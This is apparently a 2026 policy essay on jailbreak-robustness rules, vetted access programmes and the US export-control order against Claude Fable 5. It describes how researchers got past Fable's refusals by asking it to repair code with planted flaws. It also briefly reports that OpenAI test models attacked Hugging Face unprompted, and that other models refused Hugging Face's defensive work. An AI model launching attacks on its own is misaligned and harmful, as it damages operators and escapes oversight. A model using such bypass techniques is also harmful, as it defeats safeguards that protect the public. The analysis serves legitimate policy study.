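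Rules for open-weight models are most useful before the weights are published. The EU code requires safeguards to be robust against both jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. A company that honestly assesses a model with dangerous abilities might conclude that no available safeguard would still work after publication, and it would then have to keep the weights private. But the code binds only the companies that have signed it.

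The code's rules against theft don't apply to a model that is less capable than an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Open-weight models also limit the value of requiring jailbreak protection, which delays most offenders only until those models catch up. However, each new closed model starts another delay for the abilities it adds.

### One jailbreak under two kinds of rule

A law can require a result, such as a model that withstands certain attacks, or a process, such as testing the model and fixing its faults. Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release and got it to demonstrate an exploit, a case that illustrates the difference.

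Fable 5 would have violated a rule that no user may obtain exploit code, even though weaker models could also produce it. It would have met a rule against giving users significant new abilities, provided that an independent tester confirmed Anthropic's evidence. If the rule covered only publicly known attacks, compliance would depend on whether the technique was already public. The value of a rule about results therefore depends on which result it specifies. Such a rule can also reward excessive caution, because a count of jailbreaks would not include the additional harmless programming that Anthropic's fix flagged.

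The existing process rules would have required little of Anthropic. Under SB 53, the jailbreak was not a reportable incident because nobody was harmed, and Anthropic's main duty was to follow its own framework. Under the EU code, the company would have had to update its report to the AI Office only if the jailbreak materially undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so it could have concluded that no update was necessary.

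A stronger process rule could require a developer to acknowledge a report within a day, send it to an independent assessor, warn other affected companies and fix serious faults by a deadline. With such a rule, the government would have had a second opinion on how serious Amazon's finding was, and perhaps less reason to take emergency action. But a developer could follow all these steps and still release a model that a novice could jailbreak for $100.

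For that reason, it makes most sense to require a result before release, for known attacks that take little effort, and a process afterwards, for attacks that nobody foresaw. Under both requirements, xAI would have had to strengthen Grok 4.5 before selling it. Anthropic could have released Fable 5 on schedule, and would then have had a fixed time to repair it after Amazon's report.

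## Limits on who may use capable models

Somebody can eventually jailbreak even a model that meets a strict robustness requirement. A government can also limit who is able to try through access regulation, meaning rules about who may use a model or capability and after what checks.

| Limit | Effect on offenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Put off people who want to stay anonymous, and make it harder for a banned user to return | Stolen or borrowed identities |
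| Vetted users for sensitive abilities | Sharply reduce the number of people who can use those abilities | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
| Staged release | Keeps the number of users small for some weeks | The protection ends with general release |
| Export control | Excludes people by nationality or location | Domestic offenders keep their access |

In the earlier hypothetical example, 100 of a billion users intended mass harm, and the expected number of attacks was 0.05 a year. If identity checks led half of those 100 people to give up, the expected number would fall to 0.025 a year.

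Vetting can reduce the expected number of attacks much further. Suppose a developer gives the dangerous capability to only 10,000 approved professionals, who are as likely to be malicious as anyone else. The expected number of malicious people among them is 0.001. Because these professionals are skilled and don't have to beat any safeguards, suppose that one in ten of the malicious ones could carry out an attack. The expected number of attacks is then 0.0001 a year.

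Stolen accounts would probably be more dangerous than the professionals. If thieves take over one of the 10,000 accounts each year, and one thief in a hundred wants mass harm, the expected number of attacks from stolen accounts is 0.001, ten times the number expected from the professionals. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that outsiders used information from a data breach to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026.

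A staged release lowers the risk only while it lasts, unless the developer uses the time to find and repair jailbreaks. Export control excludes many offenders if most users live abroad, but nationality is a poor predictor of intent. It blocks a Canadian who repairs hospital software without stopping an American who wants to start an epidemic.

### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's restricted models

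Anthropic and OpenAI already voluntarily limit who can use their models' strongest cyber abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find flaws before attackers did. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations. By June, partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

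OpenAI preferred to verify many people rather than choose a few. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be the only one deciding who gets its tools (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, CNN, 2026). Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

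OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and exploit development. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the outer safeguards but left the model's trained refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Red customers, completed 95.0%. Someone who stole a Blue account would therefore still have needed a jailbreak, but only one that defeated the model's safety training.

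OpenAI applies stricter checks to more dangerous abilities. Individuals can apply for Blue but generally not for Red, and since September they have had to protect Blue accounts with hardware security keys. OpenAI relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only for Red customers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as "Critical", to selected Red customers. By default, their software can send requests to the model only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

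Small organisations can also get help without passing a review themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved companies, such as IBM and CrowdStrike, use the models on their customers' behalf. The customer gets the findings but never controls the model, so the developer has fewer accounts to watch.

These programmes probably give defenders most of the benefit while admitting few offenders. But a developer can relax its criteria at any time and has a commercial reason to do so. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue. A law could set minimum checks for every developer, so that none could win customers by vetting them less strictly.

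The US government has already taken part in one staged release. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve individual customers. It made the model generally available on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release and said OpenAI needed no permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If no permission was needed, companies may find it hard to tell whether the government is making a request or giving an order.

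### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected Glasswing partners. Before the release, its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

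Officials then learned that Amazon's researchers had found a bypass. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

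The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and the export control in effect became a product recall. Lutnick apparently intended this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant the model could not stay available.

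On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique and promised the government early access for testing, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for joint research.

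### The two sides and their interests

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's case on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when he refused, they issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks found it hard to see a bypass as minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

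Sacks was right that much depended on the safeguards. If they failed completely, every Fable customer would have Mythos. But a failure on one kind of request doesn't show that they would fail on other kinds.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that weaker public models could find without a bypass. It argued that recalling every model with such a fault would stop nearly all releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

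Both sides had other interests. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was losing sales and preparing to offer shares to the public. The administration was already in conflict with the company. The Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic was suing. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order.

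Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing, so it had little to gain from the withdrawal. That makes it less likely that Amazon invented the problem, but what the company told officials is still unclear. According to some accounts, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported the bypass to the Treasury Secretary, while the Financial Times reported that he had raised only broader concerns about leading models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

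### What outsiders found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. Since a model has to find a flaw to repair it, the repairs showed where the flaws were. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

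Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass, because finding, repairing and testing are everyday work for defenders. An attacker could still use the same method to find flaws in someone else's code, but would then have to build the attack. Mythos is unusually dangerous because it can build the attack by itself.

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other companies' models could review code similarly. The signatories wanted to keep a tool they used, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as its reviewer. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a partisan Democrat. Her politics matter less because anyone with the code could repeat the comparison with weaker models instead of relying on her judgement. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions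 on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that, by all accounts, the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the order, and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government's own assessment is not public, so this claim rests on the company's account.

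Moussouris had predicted that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier partly confirmed her prediction, since it stopped the technique but also flagged more ordinary programming. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after the government lifted the controls. Its safeguards permit much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain.

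### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This makes sense for blueprints or source code. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Fable user receives only the model's replies, not its weights, and the Commerce Department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

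The department could argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. The essay's response is that the rule on deemed exports excludes compiled programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, although its order covered all foreigners. At least one company sued, and according to the essay, the order's legal basis is novel and uncertain.

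A government that relies on a doubtful power may lose that power when a danger is real. The order also left a gap that matters for the single-offender argument, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable available to every American, including any who wanted to misuse it.

### When a jailbreak justifies a recall

The public evidence in the Fable case supports only one of the argument's five premises, bypass, and only for one kind of request. Nobody publicly identified an offender who wanted to use the technique. The comparisons with weaker models suggested that the technique provided no uplift. The remedy was also doubtful because an offender could get the same help from GPT-5.5.

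A rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would remove every leading model from sale, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But officials can't always wait for proof of uplift. When they first hear of a bypass, they may not know whether it exposes one minor ability or all of the model's abilities.

A temporary withdrawal can be reasonable at that stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that a complete failure of the safeguards would cause $500 million of expected damage a day. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of a complete failure is above 4%. Officials might reasonably have thought it was on the first evening. They had less reason to think so once they learned that a much weaker model could produce the same demonstration, and the withdrawal became harder to justify each day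 that no evidence of a more serious problem appeared.

thezvi proposed a test that could have settled the matter. Testers would choose real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models couldn't. Somebody who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it with Fable and the reported technique, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the person using Fable did better, the bypass provided uplift. Anthropic's published comparisons covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they are weaker evidence than this test would be.

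A sensible law would therefore let officials suspend a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, but require evidence that it helps attackers more than other available tools do before a longer suspension. Officials should also be able to act before that evidence is conclusive if the model's ability could contribute to a pandemic, because the damage from waiting could be far greater and irreversible. Eighteen days was too long to suspend a model without published evidence over a bypass like the one in Amazon's report.

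The order was hardest to justify for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations whose version already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would have been a better reason to restrict it, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak.

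Anthropic could have handled the dispute better too. thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, still believes the company should have taken Fable down when officials asked, and argued with them afterwards. A voluntary pause would probably have been shorter, and it would not have had to include Mythos.

### The costs of limiting access

A poorly targeted limit hurts defenders more than offenders. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model, according to Forlini. The refusals came from safeguards rather than an access rule, but a quick way to verify Hugging Face's staff might have solved the problem. Verification is most useful if organisations complete it before an emergency.

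Vetting also requires users to give up some privacy. A developer that checks identities has to hold sensitive personal records, and one that monitors security work may see unrepaired flaws in its customers' systems. Anyone who stole this information would have a list of valuable targets. Many businesses prefer a service that keeps none of their data, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may limit this option for its more permissive models. Such limits are hard to avoid because a developer can't look for misuse in conversations it doesn't keep.

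Rules based on nationality also burden foreigners, many of whom are defenders or safety researchers. In June, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked the administration to exempt British people and companies, and it refused. The order also threatened to shut out AISI, one of the most experienced groups at finding the jailbreaks that worried Lutnick. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check AI users' nationality. An employer that checked nationality might start giving foreign staff worse tools than their colleagues.

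Restricting access to a model gives whoever grants access power over everyone who needs it. The political scientist Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that developers are becoming gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's. OpenAI's criteria include whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a rejected applicant would find it hard to dispute OpenAI's judgment on that.

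The problem remains when officials make the decision. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had needed no review by other departments. He added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the president's executive order. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. An official with that much discretion could favour political allies, and an honest official couldn't easily prove they hadn't.

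Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce this power without giving more offenders access. These protections would be a small burden compared with losing access unexpectedly. Alex Stamos, the security specialist who organised the open letter, said that after the Fable order some customers began signing backup contracts with companies outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. If they switch, American developers will see less of the misuse that their monitoring is supposed to catch.

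### Models that nobody can recall

Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A similar order could not disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Identity checks on the download page would also do little to limit who uses the model, because the first person to pass could give the file to anyone.

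Access limits therefore provide protection for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. The latest estimates put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones overall, but the gap can be larger for a particular skill. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's estimate is slightly shorter, at four to six months.

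If Epoch AI's figure holds for Mythos 5, which came out in June, anyone will be able to download a model with similar cyber abilities around December 2026 or January 2027. Perfect safeguards on Fable would have delayed offenders until then.

That delay matters more than it may seem, because it starts again with each stronger closed model. Suppose the expected number of attacks depends on the best model offenders can use freely, and doubles at a steady rate as models improve. Keeping offenders on older models then lowers the risk at any given time.

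| How far offenders are behind | Risk doubles every six months | Risk doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% lower | 16% lower |
| 6.5 months | 53% lower | 31% lower |

These figures assume that closed models' safeguards stop every offender, so the real reduction would be smaller. They also assume that the danger grows steadily. If it instead appears suddenly, when models first become able to do some crucial task, the safeguards delay it by a few months and then give no further protection against that task.

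How defenders use those months matters as much as having them. Glasswing's partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. They reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers with proposed repairs. The delay helps much less with old industrial systems and vaccine production, where defensive work takes years.

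For open-weight models, an access rule has to apply before publication. A developer could first run the model on its own computers and give testers and defenders a few months with it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Testers might find an ability that the developer should remove or keep private, and defenders could fix some flaws before attackers had the same tool. But American law has little power over a foreign company that only publishes weights, and such a company would lose some of its lead over competitors by waiting.

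Limits on closed models might also lengthen the gap by making those models harder to copy. Moussouris wrote in July that Chinese models had been improving quickly, partly because they were trained on the outputs of American ones. She thought that the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. The withdrawal lasted only eighteen days, which was too short to test what a longer limit would do, and a developer can still collect outputs through customers who pass every check.
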